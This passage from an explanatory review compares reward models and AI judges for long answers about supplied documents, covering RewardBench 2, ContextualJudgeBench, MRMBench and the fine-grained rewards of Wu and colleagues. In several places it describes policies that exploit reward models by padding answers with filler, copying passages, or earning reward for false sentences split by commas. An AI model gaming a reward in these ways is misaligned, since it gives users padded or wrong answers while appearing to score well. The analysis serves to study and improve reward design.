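To score completeness, the judge starts from the document instead of the answer. It reads the document in segments of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), extracts everything relevant to the question from each one, and rates how well the answer covers the combined material. The judge therefore has a list of what the answer should cover, which recall at K lacks. Filler that the document supports shouldn't raise the completeness score, but it can still raise the faithfulness score by adding statements that score 1.

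The researchers tested the method on 464 pairs of answers that people had compared. They also removed one attribute at a time and had the same judge, GLM-4, compare the answers directly.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| All four scores | 66.2% |
| Without helpfulness | 63.1% |
| Without logical consistency | 62.3% |
| Without faithfulness | 57.8% |
| Without completeness | 57.8% |
| One direct comparison by the same judge | 57.1% |
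| Ordinary reward model that doesn't see the document | 58.3% |

In the direct comparison, the judge had the whole document and the same four criteria but gave one verdict. Its agreement with people was nine points lower, and it did no better than a reward model that never saw the document. This is fairly good evidence for the more elaborate method, but the benefit may come more from closer reading than from separate scores. The method retrieves or extracts evidence only for faithfulness and completeness, and removing either of these hurt performance more than removing any other attribute.

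The researchers used the scores to train two open models. They sampled ten answers to each question, paired the best with the worst, and trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization. GPT-4o then graded answers to questions about long documents. Llama-3.1-8B's average score rose from 55.0 to 59.9, and GLM-4-9B's rose from 56.6 to 62.1. When the ordinary reward model chose the pairs, the averages were 56.2 for Llama and 59.9 for GLM.

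FActScore showed small gains in the share of supported claims and a large increase in the number of claims:

| Model | Claims per answer | Supported claims | Unsupported claims per answer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 21.8 | 91.9% | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 32.9 | 92.9% | 2.3 |
| GLM-4-9B, before | 18.4 | 91.4% | 1.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, after | 28.1 | 93.6% | 1.8 |

A larger share of the claims in the answers was supported, but the answers were so much longer that they contained slightly more unsupported claims in total. The longer answers may still be better if the extra claims help answer the question rather than serve as filler.

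A small human evaluation suggests that at least some of the additions were useful. Two of the researchers compared Llama's answers to 50 questions from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They judged the trained model's answer more complete for 26% of the questions and less complete for 10%. They judged it more faithful for 32% and less faithful for 4%. The rest were ties. Because they used the same scoring principles as the AI judge, the results are better evidence for the training method than for the principles.

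### Several attributes, one label

Developers can also have a judge consider each attribute but give only one verdict. In *OpenGenAlign*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 model to label 33,000 pairs of answers this way. The tasks were answering questions from web pages, describing restaurants from structured data and summarising news articles.

The judge, o3, compared the answers on four attributes: hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and, for the questions only, attribution to sources. "Hallucination" means a lack of faithfulness to the supplied text. Comprehensiveness means using all the relevant material and addressing every part of the request. The verbosity criterion penalises answers that aren't concise and to the point. The instructions gave hallucination and comprehensiveness the most weight. The judge then stated an overall preference, and the majority of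 three such preferences became the label.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between judging the attributes separately and judging them all in one prompt, so they used the cheaper single prompt. This suggests that a capable judge can apply several criteria at once, at least when it is told what they are and which matter most. Annotators with journalism degrees agreed with o3 on 81% of 300 pairs and on 77% of the question-answering pairs among them.

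The researchers trained an ordinary single-score reward model on these labels. It matched o3's preference on 85.9% of all test pairs and 80.2% of the question-answering pairs. The best of eight existing reward models reached 78.1% and 70.0%. The researchers also used each of these two reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. o3 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 85.2% of questions with the researchers' reward model and 66.6% with the existing one.

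Since o3 supplied both the labels and these verdicts, the results mainly show that a single score can capture o3's preferences, including any biases. The existing reward model had also learned from data for other tasks. Its scores could be lower because the material was unfamiliar, so they aren't clear evidence that naming the attributes made the difference.

Two other tests, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, are less circular. Their questions require facts from several passages, and neither dataset was in the training data. The policy trained on the new reward scored 48.1 on HotpotQA, up from 38.3, and 26.4 on MuSiQue, up from 14.6. Having the reward model pick the best of four answers from the original policy gave similar gains. So a single score trained on labels that stress faithfulness and coverage can help a model correctly answer questions about supplied documents. These tests don't measure how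 complete a long answer is. Without results from a reward model trained on plain overall preferences for the same pairs, it is also unclear how much the attribute instructions contributed.

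## Tests of reward models on ready-made answers

Zhang and colleagues tested their reward model mainly against o3, the judge that had supplied its training labels. Public benchmarks are a more independent test. Researchers collect questions, prepare several answers to each and decide in advance which answer is best. The reward model scores every answer, and its accuracy is the share of questions on which the best answer gets the highest score. Researchers can also ask an AI judge to pick the best answer directly.

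Such tests take far less time than training a policy. Malik and colleagues report that their benchmark, RewardBench 2, takes about eight minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, because random guessing gives 50% with two answers and 25% with four. It also gives 25% when a judge compares two answers twice, in opposite orders, and has to be right both times.

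### One accurate answer among four

One of RewardBench 2's six subsets tests factuality and contains 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. Nine language models answered them, sometimes with an added instruction to make subtle factual errors. One question is about how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket, and a rejected answer includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes.

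GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers grouped one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each group. The researchers discarded about 30% of the groups because the two models disagreed. This removed many wrong labels, but not those where both models made the same mistake. The discarded groups were probably harder than average, so the remaining ones may make reward models look better than they are.

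Reward models had more trouble with naturally occurring errors than with induced ones, and natural errors are closer to what a policy produces in training. But more than half of the subset relies on induced errors, because natural errors alone would have yielded too few groups. This is a second reason to think the scores are somewhat inflated.

The table compares factuality with four of the other subsets. "Focus" tests whether an answer addresses the question asked, and "instructions" tests whether it follows a precise constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. The table leaves out the sixth subset, which covers questions with several equally good answers and uses a different scoring rule. The 2026 results come from *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which set aside 100 cases from each subset and tested on the rest.

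| Evaluator | Factuality | Focus | Mathematics | Instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At launch, 2025** | | | | | |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (AI judge) | 87.2% | 96.8% | 72.7% | 54.4% | 91.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (single score) | 84.6% | 98.4% | 77.6% | 66.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 (AI judge) | 82.7% | 86.2% | 74.9% | 41.9% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (AI judge) | 75.5% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 61.9% | 88.1% |
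| Average of the 21 leading models (calculated) | 76.7% | 92.7% | 71.7% | 47.0% | 92.4% |
| **Tested in 2026** | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (AI judge) | 69.1% | 88.6% | 70.7% | 45.0% | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a judging guide | 84.4% | 92.3% | 84.7% | 76.1% | 96.4% |
| RRM-32B (reward model that reasons in writing) | 55.4% | 78.9% | 76.7% | 35.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-8B (AI judge) | 52.2% | 74.4% | 59.0% | 30.0% | 69.6% |
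| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B (reward model that reasons in writing) | 39.8% | 70.8% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 44.4% |

At launch, the leading models picked the one accurate answer out of four about three-quarters of the time, well above chance but well below their results for focus and safety. An ordinary reward model with a single score did slightly better than Claude Opus 4. So a single score can reflect factual errors, at least when only one of the four answers is accurate. LFQA-E tested finer distinctions between answers of similar quality, and an earlier Skywork reward model did little better than chance on it.

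The 2026 factuality scores are no higher than the best ones from 2025, but Yue and colleagues mostly tested small models, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash isn't among the strongest of its year. Their most interesting result is that a judging guide, a page of instructions on how to compare answers and what to put first, raised DeepSeek's factuality score by 15 points. General instructions don't supply facts such as how cricket scoring works, so DeepSeek had probably been overlooking errors it could recognise, or giving them too little weight. The guide may also reflect patterns specific to this benchmark, because DeepSeek wrote it from 100 labelled cases in the same subset. The jump in the safety score from 68% to 96% looks like a result of such patterns.

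Having the judge write its own list of criteria for each question did not help, and DeepSeek's factuality score fell from 69% to 65%. Yue and colleagues attribute this to the judge leaving out important criteria or applying its criteria too rigidly, since it writes the list before seeing the answers.

Training data make a large difference to how well a single score registers factual errors. Malik and colleagues trained reward models of the same design on two collections of preferences:

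| Starting model | Training preferences | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 74.3% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Both | 81.3% | 86.5% |

The Tulu preferences were better for factuality and the Skywork preferences for focus, and combining them kept most of both advantages. The same pattern appeared with other starting models. However, the Tulu preferences are GPT-4o's judgements, and GPT-4o also supplied the first round of factuality labels. A reward model that learned GPT-4o's mistakes would be penalized here only for the ones Claude had caught.

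### Longer answers and buried errors

Most benchmarks use answers no longer than a few hundred words. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on answers that average about 3,000 tokens. Its five tasks are open questions from Quora, questions about supplied documents, chat, writing and mathematics. The mathematics task uses pairs of answers, and the other tasks use one good answer and three worse ones.

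The table shows eight of the 22 models for which Huang and colleagues list results. Overall scores across all 22 range from 60.9% to 74.9%.

| Model | Type | Questions | Documents | Chat | Writing | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | Single score | 87.5% | 57.3% | 72.8% | 78.6% | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | AI judge | 58.0% | 70.6% | 80.5% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 74.6% |
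| Claude Opus 4 | AI judge | 57.1% | 71.9% | 75.4% | 79.4% | 80.1% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Single score | 59.7% | 77.5% | 78.3% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AI judge | 58.0% | 60.4% | 72.5% | 72.2% | 90.2% | 73.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Single score | 85.9% | 57.7% | 74.9% | 74.5% | 71.7% | 71.5% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Single score | 55.8% | 69.8% | 62.3% | 66.6% | 69.4% | 65.4% |
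| GPT-4o | AI judge | 46.5% | 59.6% | 59.1% | 56.9% | 73.1% | 60.9% |

Open questions were the hardest task for most models. Two recent Skywork reward models scored above 85%, while the other 20 scored between 46% and 61%. Those two were among the weakest on documents, so their lead probably comes more from their training data than from a general skill at judging long answers.

It is also unclear what the labels measure. GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each question and scored the four answers against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen answer beat the other three. Yet when GPT-4o compared the four answers directly, its choice matched the label for only 46.5% of the open questions. Either GPT-4o is poor at direct comparison, or which answer counts as best depends heavily on the procedure, as it did when people graded answers rather than choosing between them.

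The chosen answers were also longer than the rejected ones, averaging 1,463 tokens against 1,013 on open questions and 995 against 640 on documents. Huang and colleagues point out that longer answers often contain more useful information, but a reward model could still do fairly well on these tasks by scoring longer answers higher. That approach was of no use on LFQA-E.

An evaluator's score also depends on how it grades the answers. GPT-4.1's overall score dropped from 74.6% to 53.1% when it graded each answer separately, because it often gave a good answer and a worse one the same grade, which the benchmark counts as an error.

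A second experiment by Huang and colleagues avoids both the doubtful labels and the difference in length. Gemini wrote answers to 100 questions at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers made two copies of each answer, with one insertion per 1,000 tokens. They inserted false statements into one copy and similar but true statements at the same places in the other, so the copies differ only in whether the insertions are true. A parallel version used harmful content instead of false statements, and the two versions together have 7,200 pairs.

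The researchers tested one model of each type. GPT-4o did fairly well on answers of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally worse on longer ones. It most often missed errors in the middle of an answer. The ordinary reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, handled long answers better, but its performance depended strongly on where the error was. It detected errors best near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest that training led it to rely mostly on the later part of the text.

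This result comes from only two models, so it may not hold for reward models in general. But it is unusually direct evidence that the penalty for a false statement depends on its position. Min and colleagues found that errors become more common later in a biography, where this reward model is most sensitive to them. A false claim in the opening paragraph, which readers are most likely to see, may reduce a policy's reward less.

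### Gaps in an answer

Unlike these tests, ContextualJudgeBench separates missing information from other faults, though only for answers based on supplied documents. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which has 2,000 pairs in eight sets of about 250. Two sets test whether a judge can tell when the right response is to decline for lack of evidence. The other six test faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, each with one set for question answering and one for summaries.

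The better answer in each pair is the more faithful one. If both are equally faithful, the more complete one is better, and if they are also equally complete, the more concise one is better. The researchers put this order into the judges' instructions.

A language model made some of the completeness pairs for questions by taking a good answer, deleting the sentences based on certain sources and expanding others. The altered answer is still faithful and about as long as the original, but it leaves out information. Other pairs come from Wu and colleagues' error annotations, which mark missing information. The less complete answer to a question is slightly longer on average (113 tokens against 98), so preferring longer answers doesn't help a reward model.

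Each judge saw every pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so guessing gives 25%.

| Judge | Faithfulness, questions | Faithfulness, summaries | Completeness, questions | Completeness, summaries | Conciseness, questions | Conciseness, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.4% | 59.2% | 48.4% | 63.7% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.0% | 50.4% | 41.2% | 60.6% | 20.4% | 26.2% |
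| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 50.8% | 39.6% | 56.2% | 12.9% | 22.5% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 60.8% | 54.8% | 40.8% | 53.4% | 44.7% | 36.1% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | 38.8% | 31.6% | 38.4% | 26.7% | 29.4% | 21.3% |

When judging answers to questions, o1 recognised the more faithful answer far more reliably than the more complete one, and none of the 20 judges reached 50% on completeness. On summaries, o1 did slightly better on completeness than on faithfulness.

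Even these completeness scores overstate how well the judges assess completeness. The researchers had GPT-4o check whether six judges that explain their verdicts had based each correct verdict on the right criterion. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when only verdicts that passed this check were counted. Judges usually chose the faithful answer because it was faithful, but often chose the complete answer for some other reason. Giving a judge only the relevant criterion, instead of the full order of priority, made little difference to overall accuracy.

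In many of the conciseness pairs, the worse answer is the better one with quotations from the documents added, which makes it longer without changing its substance. o1 chose the shorter answer both times in only 15% of the question pairs. Guessing would give 25%, so o1 tended to prefer the longer answer, although its instructions favoured the concise one.

The benchmark also included two tools that score attributes separately. MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model that only checks whether documents support a text, scored 83.2% on faithfulness for questions and 70.4% for summaries. It roughly matched o1 on questions and beat it on summaries, although MiniCheck has the advantage of scoring each answer alone, so the order of the answers can't affect it. RAGAS, a set of automatic measures for document-based answers, scored only 22% to 23% on completeness, lower than most of the judges, partly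 because its completeness score counted only if it also rated the two answers as equally faithful.

These results are for AI judges. Xu and colleagues left out ordinary reward models because they knew of none built for document-based answers, and a model that gives only a single score can't be told which criterion to apply. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) later tested 14 open language models and several specialist reward models on the same benchmark. Before any further training, the models did only slightly better than chance, and most favoured shorter answers. The scoring method partly explains the language models' preference for shorter answers, because it added up the log-probabilities of an answer's words. Each word's log-probability is negative, so every extra word lowers the total. Retraining on document-based pairs raised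 benchmark scores.

Few other tests isolate completeness. RewardBench 2 has no subset for it, and LFQA-E combines accuracy and coverage in one verdict. Franzone and colleagues built a legal benchmark that included completeness as a criterion and counted an answer as complete if it contained the essential rule, condition or exception. But completeness ranked last among the criteria, so it determined which answer was better only when the two tied on all the others.

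*C2-Faith* (2026) tested model judges on reasoning chains. One judge, o4-mini, flagged 92% of the chains in which the researchers had corrupted a step. When the researchers deleted steps instead, the judges' coverage scores correlated only weakly with how much was missing. The highest correlation was 0.33, when 70% of the steps were gone. A deleted reasoning step differs from a fact missing from an answer about baldness or the Great Lakes, but in both cases the judge has to notice an omission.

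### What a reward model encodes and what it scores

A reward model's accuracy doesn't show why it scores one answer above another. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a short, correct answer calling mitochondria the powerhouses of the cell scores 1.23, while a long, wrong answer about them scores −0.92. The gap could reflect correctness, brevity or both.

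Their benchmark, MRMBench, looks inside the reward model instead. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal representation of the question and answer, $h$:

$$r(x,y) = h \cdot w_r$$

Huo and colleagues keep the reward model fixed and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a human label from $h$. If the probe can separate correct answers from incorrect ones, $h$ contains information about correctness. The benchmark has probes for correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and harmlessness, but not for completeness.

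| Model | Correctness, two labels | Correctness, three labels | Verbosity, two labels | Verbosity, three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 51.5% | 82.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B baseline | 69.4% | 46.5% | 79.1% | 61.9% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 72.1% | 47.0% | 82.2% | 65.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 74.5% | 28.2% | 81.2% | 62.5% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 74.5% | 27.2% | 82.2% | 62.1% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively but struggle to capture every attribute at once. Their evidence on correctness looks weaker than that conclusion suggests. With two labels, two reward models built on different language models both scored exactly 74.5% on correctness and 90.9% on complexity. The probe would produce identical scores like these if it gave every answer the more common label. If about 74.5% of the test answers are labelled correct, none of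 the five models in the table beat that strategy. With three labels for correctness, the same two models fell below the 33% that random guessing would give, and the best of the five reached 51.5%.

Even a perfect probe wouldn't establish that correctness affects the score, because the probe learns its own weights and the score uses different ones. Suppose the representation contains two numbers, an answer's factual precision and its number of claims. For the Great Lakes question, Answer A (four correct lakes and Champlain) is (0.8, 5) and Answer B (two correct lakes) is (1.0, 2). A probe that reads the first number always identifies the more accurate answer. But if the reward weights are (0, 0.2), precision has no effect on the score, and A scores 1.0 while B scores 0.4.

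Huo and colleagues therefore also measured how close an answer's representation is to typical examples of each attribute. They treat closeness as a sign that the reward relies on that attribute, though it doesn't establish this either, for the same reason. Some answers were far from all six attributes, so it is unknown what their rewards depend on. Leaving these answers out of training raised the policy's win rate against its starting point from 57.3% to 62.5%, while leaving out the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. This suggests that the unexplained rewards were less reliable than the rest.

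To find out whether truth affects the score, researchers have to change whether a claim is true and keep everything else the same. Huang and colleagues came close to this by inserting errors. A matching test for completeness would replace a required fact with filler of the same length.

### Answers the test did not include

All these benchmarks use answers that other models or people wrote beforehand. During training, a policy writes new answers, and the ones that score well are reinforced. Suppose a reward model judges every ordinary answer correctly but always prefers answers with filler, and 5% of the test questions involve filler. The reward model will score 95%, but a policy trained on it can still learn to add filler to every answer.

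Selecting the best of several candidate answers puts mild pressure of this kind on a reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the results, and factuality was the best predictor of the benchmark's six subsets. The benchmark was much worse at predicting the quality of policies trained with reinforcement learning. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) found that with some reward models, accuracy stopped improving or fell as the number of candidates grew towards 32. More candidates make it more likely that at least one is wrong in a way that the reward model scores highly.

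Replacing AI-made labels with human ones would not settle which answers are correct either. Wang and colleagues examined HelpSteer2, in which several people rated each answer's correctness from 0 to 4. For 42% of the answers, the highest and lowest ratings differed by at least two points.

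## Training with one overall reward or with separate rewards

A reward model's accuracy on existing answers matters less than what a policy learns from its scores. In the most direct comparison for question answering, Wu and colleagues trained the same language model once on an overall preference reward and once on separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. The same people supplied the labels for both versions.

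### One group of annotators, two kinds of feedback

The QA-Feedback dataset takes its questions from ASQA, the collection of ambiguous questions. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages that contain the relevant facts, so the task resembles reading comprehension, and "factuality" means faithfulness to those passages. The dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing.

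The researchers first trained T5-large, a language model with under a billion parameters, on 1,000 human-written answers. This model then answered the remaining training questions and the development questions. Fifteen crowdworkers, chosen through a trial task, marked the faults in one answer per question. They highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and then any false or unverifiable statements in the rest. They also identified sentences in the passages that contained information missing from the answer, and wrote a corrected answer.

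For the overall feedback, the same workers compared four answers to each question in pairs. They were asked to consider every error they could find but didn't have to mark any. Both tasks took about six minutes and paid about $1.65 per question, so the two methods had about the same labelling budget.

Two workers agreed on whether a sentence had a factual error 92% of the time, and on whether an answer was complete 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues say that agreement on pairwise preferences was lower. Some of the 85% agreement would be expected by chance, because the workers called 75% of answers incomplete, and two people who gave that verdict at random, at the same rate, would agree 62.5% of the time.

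The instructions also set an unusual standard for completeness. An answer had to include every direct answer in the passages, plus any background that the human-written reference answer also used. Only 31% of the passage sentences that workers marked as missing contained a direct answer, and the rest contained background. Asked when the Rams, an American football team, went to St. Louis, ChatGPT replied that they moved in 1995 and were known as the St. Louis Rams until 2015. The policy trained on separate rewards first explained what the Rams are, then described their founding in Cleveland in 1936 and their move to Los Angeles in 1946. Wu and colleagues think ChatGPT's replies lack necessary background, but many readers would call its answer here complete and the policy's padded. Higher completeness on QA-Feedback therefore partly reflects the amount of detail in an answer.

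### Adding the three scores

All the reward models in the comparison use Longformer-base, a small language model that can read long inputs.

| Reward model | What it scores | Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Each sub-sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 69.6% |
| Factuality | Each sentence, compared with the passages | +1 or −1 | 77.8% |
| Completeness | The whole answer | Any number | 70.9% of pairs |
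| Overall preference | The whole answer | Any number | 57.2% of pairs |

None of these models is very accurate. About 68% of the sentences used to train the factuality model had no error, so a model that always predicted "no error" would probably score close to 68%.

Wu and colleagues take the gap between 70.9% and 57.2% as support for the idea that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective than a single kind of fault. But people chose the preferred answers used to test one model, while software produced the completeness labels used to test the other. The software matched each part of the corrected answer to a passage sentence, then ranked other answers by how well they covered those sentences. A reward model can probably learn such a mechanical rule more easily than it can predict people's preferences, so the gap doesn't show that people judge completeness more consistently than overall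 quality.

During training, the policy receives a reward after each token $a_t$:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$ of the answer, and $T_j^k$ is the position where that segment ends. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so most tokens get no reward from the reward models. The last term is the usual penalty for departing from the starting policy, where $s_t$ is the text so far. The weights $w_k$ are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. The researchers chose these weights by trying combinations until all three scores rose during training.

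Their example is an answer to the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The first sentence falsely says that boiling takes longer there, and the second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature. With separate rewards, the first sentence gets +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, the second gets +0.3 and +0.5, and the whole answer gets +0.3 for completeness. An overall reward model gives the same answer a single score of −0.35 at the end.

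The separate rewards add up to +0.9, which is high for an answer that gets the main point wrong. Their advantage is that the penalty comes right after the false sentence, so training can make that sentence less likely without discouraging the true one.

### Both rewards improved both attributes

The table shows scores on the test questions, averaged over three training runs. Relevance is the share of sub-sentences that the reward models classified as error-free, and factuality is the same share for full sentences. Completeness is the average output of the completeness model, and its zero point is arbitrary.

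| Policy | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 |
| Overall preference reward | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 |
| Separate rewards | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
| Supervised training on all the human-written answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 |

Separate rewards did best, but the overall reward also improved both factuality and completeness. It raised factuality by 0.032, about half of the 0.067 gain from separate rewards, and completeness by 0.154, about four-fifths of the 0.192 gain. It did so even though its reward model picked the preferred answer only 57% of the time. The test also favours separate rewards, because the models that provided those rewards during training also graded the answers.

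Human evaluation on 200 test questions avoids that bias. Annotators marked far fewer factual errors in answers from the policy trained with the overall reward than in those from the starting model, and fewer still in answers from the policy trained with separate rewards. In direct comparisons, the two policies' answers were equally complete on 71% of questions. The policy with separate rewards gave the more complete answer on 39 questions (19.5%) and the policy with the overall reward did so on 19 (9.5%), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

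The two policies were closer in overall quality. Annotators preferred the one trained with separate rewards on 30.5% of questions (61) and the one trained with a single overall reward on 24.5% (49), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training with the overall reward therefore showed no advantage in overall quality, which that reward was meant to capture.

The clearest drawback of the overall reward was that its policy produced more irrelevant material than the starting model. When asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, the year Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden, the starting model wrongly gave Meighen one continuous term until 1926. Both trained policies correctly gave his two separate terms, but the one trained with the overall reward also included the years he led the Conservative Party.

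### Weakening or removing a reward

Wu and colleagues also trained policies with one of the three rewards missing. These scores are for the development questions, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Rewards used | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
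| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large parts of the passages. Its completeness score nearly tripled, but the relevance model classified three-quarters of its sub-sentences as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Answers averaged 179 tokens with a limit of 200, which suggests that many were near the limit and would have been longer without it.

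Without the factuality reward, the policy tended to answer directly and ignore the passages, which led to many invented claims. Without the completeness reward, answers were concise and mostly factual but left out relevant information. Removing the completeness reward had the mildest effect of the three, and completeness still ended up above its starting level, so the other two rewards evidently helped improve it.

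One question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012. The passages give only the total cost of the disaster, about $2 billion, which includes compensation and scrapping. With all three rewards, the policy reported that figure as the total cost. Without the factuality reward, it gave $2 billion as the cost of raising the ship. Without the relevance reward, it retold the entire salvage operation and gave the total cost twice. Without the completeness reward, it left out the accident and gave the ship the delivery date of a sister ship, the *Costa Pacifica*.

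Changing the weight on relevance had similar, smaller effects. On the test questions, raising it from 0.3 to 0.4 shortened answers from 99 tokens to 75, and reduced factuality from 0.816 to 0.760 and completeness from 0.139 to −0.231. This increase of 0.1 cancelled most of the gain in factuality and left answers less complete than before training. Lowering the weight to 0.2 lengthened answers to 110 tokens, and raised factuality to 0.860 and completeness to 0.241.

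The researchers' explanation is that the relevance reward discourages quoting the passages, which makes answers shorter, less complete and more prone to error. The reward formula suggests another reason. The table below shows the combined relevance and factuality reward for one more sentence, assuming that the reward models judge it correctly and ignoring the other terms.

| Added sentence | Relevance weight 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
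|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, irrelevant, no comma | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Supported, irrelevant, one comma | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Unsupported, relevant, no comma | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Unsupported, relevant, one comma | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 |

A comma splits a sentence into two sub-sentences, each of which gains or loses its own relevance reward, while the whole sentence gets only one factuality reward. At the weights used in the main comparison, a false but relevant sentence with a comma gets 0.1 points. At the highest relevance weight, it gets 0.3. With no relevance reward, any supported sentence gets 0.5, whatever it is about, so adding supported filler always increases the total reward. When training with separate rewards, getting the number of times each reward is given right is therefore as important as getting the relative importance of the attributes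 right.

### Separate attributes or more frequent feedback?

The main comparison changes both what is rewarded and when. The overall reward is one score for general quality at the end of an answer, while the separate rewards cover three attributes and mostly arrive during the answer. Either difference could explain the better results.

A second experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that how often a model is rewarded can matter by itself. They trained GPT-2 to continue text without becoming toxic, using the Perspective API, an existing toxicity detector, as the reward model. One version received a score at the end, while the other received a score after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity since the previous sentence. The sentence scores add up to the final score, apart from a constant, so both versions are rewarded for the same texts and differ only in when the reward arrives.

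Feedback after each sentence reduced the toxicity measure from 0.192 to 0.081, compared with 0.130 for feedback at the end, and produced more fluent text. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers tuned the two versions separately, and the sentence-level one had a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model. But it suggests that some of the improvement in question answering came from feedback that located the policy's errors, which an overall reward could also provide if it scored each sentence.

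To separate the two explanations, researchers could add up the three attribute scores and give the total as a reward only at the end of the answer. If a policy trained this way still beat the one trained with the overall reward, the attributes would explain the advantage. The two rewards would still rely on different kinds of labels, however, since workers who mark errors and write corrections provide different information from workers who choose between answers.

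### Adding factuality to an overall reward

Developers can combine the two kinds of reward. *ALARM* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) started with the same questions and the same T5-large model but scored overall quality with UltraRM-13B, a general-purpose reward model. Its method adds a reward for a particular attribute only when an answer's overall score is already high.

To choose the attribute, they generated two answers to each training question and checked how often each candidate reward ranked them differently from the overall reward. The candidates were Wu and colleagues' three reward models and answer length. The factuality reward differed least often, by a clear margin, so they kept it and dropped the others, including completeness.

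During training, an answer whose overall score is below a threshold receives only that score as its reward. About 70% of the starting model's sampled answers were below the threshold. An answer above it also receives a factuality bonus, which a mathematical transformation keeps positive so that crossing the threshold never lowers the reward. Because answers below the threshold get no bonus, a bad answer can't make up for its faults with a few accurate sentences.

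| Training reward | Overall score | Factuality | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall only | 0.608 | 0.736 | 88 |
| Factuality only | 0.538 | 0.752 | 117 |
| Sum of both | 0.598 | 0.738 | 99 |
| ALARM | 0.617 | 0.752 | 98 |

ALARM matched the factuality of the policy trained on factuality alone and had the highest overall score. The plain sum scored lower on both measures, so the rule for combining scores made a difference in this case. But the differences are small. Wu and colleagues, averaging slightly differently, measured a factuality score of 0.749 for the same starting model, so none of these policies clearly became more factual than before training.

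GPT-3.5 also compared the answers. Excluding ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, it preferred ALARM to the overall reward 59% of the time, and the factuality-only policy to the overall reward 56% of the time. It had no clear preference between ALARM and the factuality-only policy. Length may partly explain these results, since the policy trained with the overall reward wrote the shortest answers and GPT-3.5 favoured detail in the Tencent study.

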